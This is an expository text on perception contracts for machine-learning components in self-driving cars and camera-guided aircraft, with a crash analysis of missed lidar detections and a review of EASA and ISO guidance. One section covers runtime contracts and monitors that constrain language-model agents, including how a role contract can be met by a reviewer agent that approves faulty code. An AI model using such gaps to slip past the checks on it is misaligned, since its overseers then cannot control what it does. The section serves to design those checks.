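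The method was tested on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose network had been trained only on images from clear mornings. When it began to rain 20 seconds into the run, the network's errors jumped, and without a monitor the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. With the monitor and the fallback, it met the safety target with few false alarms. Calibration needed orders of magnitude fewer images than training the network.

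Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms, because a car checks so many images. At 20 checks a second, a rate of one in a thousand means 72 false alarms an hour. To get only one in ten hours, the rate has to be about one in 720,000. Even then, if perception fails once in a thousand hours, 99% of the alarms are false, and a driver may learn to ignore them. Waiting for five alarms in a row removes most isolated ones, but it takes a quarter of a second, and a car at 30 m/s travels 7.5 m in that time. A false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a motorway can also cause an accident.

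Sometimes no command is safe for every state in the network's set. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's set contains "left of the line and pointing left" and "right of the line and pointing right". The first state requires a right turn and the second a left turn, so the shield permits nothing. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state, and suggest that the aircraft then stop or return control to the pilot. They also recommend calculating before deployment how often stuck states occur. Controllers based on barrier functions usually avoid this problem by adding a slack variable, which lets the optimiser pick the command that breaks the rule least. The vehicle then always has a command but loses its guarantee, so the engineer should treat a large slack value as an alarm.

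A controller that requires a fallback avoids places without one if it can. Suppose a drone can fly 20 m safely after losing its camera, and its route crosses a river 60 m wide. In the middle third of the river it can't reach either bank, so the controller will reject the crossing or search for a bridge to follow. An aircraft about to touch down can't detour, so its safety depends on the camera's estimates being within the contract, or on a second instrument, such as a radio beacon, that still works in glare that makes the camera fail.

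## Components for which a contract is hard to write

The lane-keeping car and the camera-guided aircraft suit perception contracts unusually well. Their percepts are a few numbers, and a good instrument can measure the correct value of each. Their controllers are separate programs, and textbook equations describe how the vehicles move. The proof of correctness depends on nearly all of these properties, and a test of conformance depends on those correct values.

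Even lane keeping can lack a single ground truth. At roadworks, old white lines and new yellow ones may mark two different lanes, so the distance from the lane centre has two values. An engineer has to decide which one the contract refers to before testing any network.

### Scenes with a varying number of objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as car or pedestrian. It can miss a real object, report one that isn't there, or put a box in the wrong place. Because the list has no fixed length, a rule must match boxes to real objects before anyone can subtract the true values from the estimates. The matching rule also hides some errors. If it requires the overlap between the detected box and the true box to be at least 70% of the area they cover together, a detector can place a 4 m car 0.7 m too far away and still count as correct.

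The state also grows with the number of objects. On a flat road, each object's position and velocity take four numbers, so ten objects take forty. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals would give 10⁴⁰ cells.

Most objects around a vehicle don't matter at any given moment. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) criticises the usual accuracy measures because one vehicle may be critical to detect and another irrelevant to the driving task. It proposes a measure that ranks detectors by how well they find the critical objects. *EPSM* (2025) combines a safety score for objects with one for lanes, but concedes that the result can't guarantee a safe vehicle. Such scores help a team choose between two detectors, but they don't establish what score would make the vehicle safe.

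Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from crashes instead. They divide crashes by driving scenario and work out which sequences of detector errors would cause a crash in each. For a single frame, they define a function from the correct list of boxes to a set of dangerous wrong lists. The corresponding perception contract would permit every list outside that set. When a vehicle approaches a stopped car, the dangerous lists are those in which no box matches the car directly ahead. The other boxes may all be wrong, so the analysis can ignore the other objects.

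### Fourteen missed detections

The vehicle in the case study drives at up to 11.11 m/s (40 km/h). PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar measurements, runs ten times a second and sends its detections to a tracker, which drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. The vehicle should brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop 4 m behind a stopped car, so from full speed it has to start braking 34.7 m from the car. In an emergency it can brake at 2.86 m/s².

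If the tracker drops the car ahead, the vehicle may stop braking and speed up. Salay and colleagues used calculation and simulation to find the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable. The worst case begins 19.65 m from the stopped car:

1. By then the vehicle has slowed from 11.11 to about 7.9 m/s.
2. It loses the car and accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 s. It is now 15.5 m from the car and moving at 9.4 m/s.
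3. Emergency braking from that speed takes 15.4 m, so a slightly longer interruption ends in a crash.

At ten frames a second, 0.48 s rounds up to five frames. The tracker bridges another nine, so 14 missed frames in a row cause a crash and the vehicle can tolerate 13.

This count assumes that the tracker is already following the stopped car and picks it up again at the first new detection. If the detector has not yet detected the car when the vehicle reaches the 34.7 m mark, the tracker has no track to maintain, and the vehicle continues at 11.11 m/s. Emergency braking from that speed takes 21.6 m, which leaves 13.1 m, and the vehicle covers that distance in 1.18 s. In that case, 12 missed frames are enough to cause a crash.

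To get a probability, Salay and colleagues treat an approach as a crash if 14 or more misses occur anywhere in the 55 frames of a full stop, because scattered misses can also be dangerous. Treating every such approach as a crash errs on the safe side. They measure the miss rate on KITTI, a public set of driving data recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight, and treat scenes with more than ten nearby objects separately.

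| Scene | Test frames | Miss rate | Upper limit at 99% confidence | Approaches with 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 in 100,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 206 in 100,000 |

Weighted by how often crowded scenes occur, the bound is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Assuming a stopped car every 500 m, that allows a crash every 5,000 km, which is far worse than human drivers do. Almost 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, although the measured miss rate was lower there than in ordinary scenes. The upper limit on the miss rate in crowded scenes is high because there were only 67 crowded frames. If more crowded frames supported the 6.7% limit found for ordinary scenes, the bound would fall by a factor of more than eight.

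The last column treats misses as independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognises one stopped car in a thousand, its miss rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the vehicle crashes in one approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound.

The count of misses can also be used during operation. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the nine and five frames in a monitor for a camera-based detector.

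### Requirements stated as rates

Some teams write requirements for a detector directly as rates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) does so for a simulated system that brakes for pedestrians. When radar tracks an object less than 4 s from a collision, the requirements for the network include these:

- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
- It produces at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
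- It places pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses no pedestrian in more than one image.

The second requirement counts errors per image because nobody can count the objects that a detector rightly left out.

The fourth is stricter than it looks. If misses are independent, a network that misses 7% of pedestrians stays within the limit of one miss in five images only 96% of the time. To reach 99%, it needs a miss rate of about 3.3%. Yet if each sequence shows one pedestrian, a network that misses 1% of pedestrians in every image and recognises the rest in every image meets both requirements. A contract that has to hold in every state would exclude that network.

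*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the maximum miss rate from a safety objective. In its example, an emergency braking system has to recognise a sign, and the software confirms the sign only after enough detections in a series of images. The safety objective limits the probability that the software fails to confirm a sign that is there. Suppose the software needs four detections in ten images, and the objective allows one failure in 100,000. The software fails if the model misses the sign in at least seven of the ten images, so a miss rate of 10% per image is just low enough if misses are independent between images.

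*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) works in the other direction, from measured performance to the behaviour of the system. As in the probabilistic analysis of TaxiNet, it combines a confusion matrix with the controller to calculate how likely the system is to meet its requirement. It also varies precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the network reports, so that an engineer can compare how missed objects and false detections affect the whole system. The trade-off between the two matters because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image has perfect recall but stops the car at every empty crossing. A confusion matrix suits a network that gives each image one label better than one that outputs a list of objects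 of varying length.

### Networks that turn images into actions

Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a network to follow an indoor track. It maps camera images directly to driving commands without outputting an offset or heading, so there is no percept for a contract to limit.

An engineer can limit the action instead. Let u be the sideways move that such a network commands for the simplified car, so that the next offset is d + u. The car stays within 1.2 m of the centre exactly when u lies between −1.2 − d and 1.2 − d. In general, the permitted actions in state x are

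A(x) = {u : f(x, u) ∈ I}

This contract is correct by definition. It is closely related to the loosest perception contract, which contains every estimate for which the controller outputs an action in A(x). Santa Cruz and Shoukry's limit on the pitch command of a landing aircraft was a contract of this kind.

The hard part is then finding the invariant I. With a separate controller, an engineer can usually take I from the proof under perfect perception. Without one, the engineer has to compute a control invariant set, and doing so on a grid of states soon becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Conforming to A(x) also does not ensure good driving. For example, a network that always commands u = 0 conforms everywhere in the simplified car's invariant, but a car that starts 1.2 m from the centre stays 1.2 m from it.

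Testing also becomes less informative. Fremont and colleagues showed that TaxiNet's controller was not at fault by rerunning the system's failures with the ground truth in place of the network's estimates. This is impossible when the network has no place to insert a correct estimate. An action contract would accept the slow car that mistakes three lanes for two, because its steering is harmless at low speed. The fault would appear only in tests at high speed, so the test set has to vary speed as well as the view.

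The other option is to train the network to report an interpretable quantity as well, such as the offset or the positions of nearby vehicles. What this achieves depends on how the action uses it:

- If a separate controller computes the action only from the reported numbers, an ordinary perception contract applies. But the vehicle can no longer react to anything the numbers leave out, such as a ball rolling into the road.
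- If the network computes the action by another route, a correct offset is no evidence about the steering. The network may report 1.0 m to the right and steer further right.
- If a checker uses the reported numbers to replace any unsafe action, the steering itself needs no proof. The reported numbers still have to conform to a contract, and when they are wrong the checker may override a good action.

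The third arrangement leaves the network mostly unconstrained, but it requires a perception module good enough for the checker to rely on, and building one is much of the work the team hoped to avoid by mapping images straight to actions.

### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and chooses which tools to use, such as a file editor or a payment service. Several recent papers propose contracts for these agents, but they use the word in different senses.

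*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts Meyer's design by contract to teams of agents. Each contract specifies an agent's role, the inputs it requires and the outputs it must deliver. A Reviewer, for example, must deliver a review log, but the contract does not require the log to be correct, so a log that approves faulty code would satisfy it.

Other proposals limit behaviour while the agent runs. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes three. AgentSpec is a language for rules that block or correct an agent's actions. Agent Behavioral Contracts limits how far behaviour may drift and gives statistical guarantees that the agent stays within those limits. Agent Contracts limits the resources that cooperating agents may use. The paper's own framework, AgentBound, enforces rules that the owner has signed and issues a signed receipt as evidence of each check.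 *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to behaviour over time and builds on earlier work on monitoring temporal-logic formulas.

An agent is easier to supervise than a car in one respect, because the surrounding program receives each tool call exactly as the agent wrote it and can refuse it, whereas a car has to infer its position from a camera. Most of the other assumptions behind perception contracts fail for agents. The same model interprets the input and chooses the action, so there is no separate controller to verify. No instrument measures whether a summary is fair or what a user meant by a vague request. No one has a model of how a customer or a website will respond, so an engineer can't prove that a set of good outcomes is invariant.

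Resource limits are an exception. If all of an agent's payments pass through a program that refuses any payment that would take the total above $100, then by induction the total never exceeds $100, whatever the model does. In the assume-guarantee rule, the assumption about the model is just "true". The state is a running total that the program keeps, so it has a definite value and trivial dynamics. The proof does not cover whether the agent spends the $100 sensibly. Most of these contracts are therefore closer to access rules than to perception contracts.

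### What aviation and automotive guidance asks for

Safety engineers for aircraft and cars already divide the work in a similar way, passing the whole system's requirements down to its components and then gathering evidence that each component meets its share. Machine learning makes the first step harder. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that it may be difficult to fully describe the behaviour of machine learning systems by passing down requirements.

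A contract states only the part of a component's behaviour that safety depends on, so it fits much of EASA's Concept Paper. Issue 02, from March 2024, gives guidance to companies that want approval for machine learning in aviation.

| What the guidance asks for | What a perception contract adds |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the machine-learning component | The permitted estimates, with a proof that they are sufficient |
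| Parameters and ranges for its operating conditions | The set of conditions in which the network has to conform |
| A report to the safety assessment on requirements that arise during development | Conditions that the proof had to exclude, such as glare |
| Verification of every requirement | A precise pass or fail for each image, but no proof for all images |
| Performance measures that estimate failure probabilities conservatively | An upper bound from the share of runs with a violation |

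The second row matches the landing study well. According to the guidance, the range of one condition may depend on the value of another, as DaRePC found for the sun's angle and the ambient light.

The last row follows from the soundness theorem. If the contract and the vehicle model are correct, accidents can't be more frequent than runs with violations, though this bound will often be far too high. EASA also warns that errors measured on data sets are averages, and says in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analyses is challenging. A contract doesn't remove that problem, because the evidence that a component conforms to it is also statistical.

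Issue 02 of EASA's guidance, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 03 that adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and asked for comments by 12 August. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act.

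SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a companion standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. According to their joint committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard was still in preparation in August 2025, and the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited outside comments on the draft and described it as a process standard for development and certification. A contract would be one product of such a process, and the team would still need procedures for its data, training and software.

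For cars, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by shortcomings in an AI component's output. It has clauses on deriving safety requirements for the component, on limiting how often its output is inadequate, and on the assurance argument, the structured case that the evidence supports the safety claim. A contract would help most with deriving the requirements. Salay and colleagues called this step the missing link in 2021, because safety cases at the time had claims about crashes at the top and detection rates at the bottom, with no argument to connect them. ISO/PAS 8800 also has separate clauses on data sets, on virtual and physical testing, and on approval after retraining, for which a contract supplies at most the pass criterion.

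A contract also helps a team work out what to recheck when something changes. When an approved system moves to another airport, EASA expects new data and a review of the operating conditions, but not a new validation of the requirements. The contract method divides the work in the same way. As long as the aircraft moves as the model allows, the proof about the controller still holds, and the team only has to test conformance on images from the new airport. If the aircraft's approach speed rises beyond the modelled range, the team must write a new contract and test the network against it, even if the network has not been retrained.
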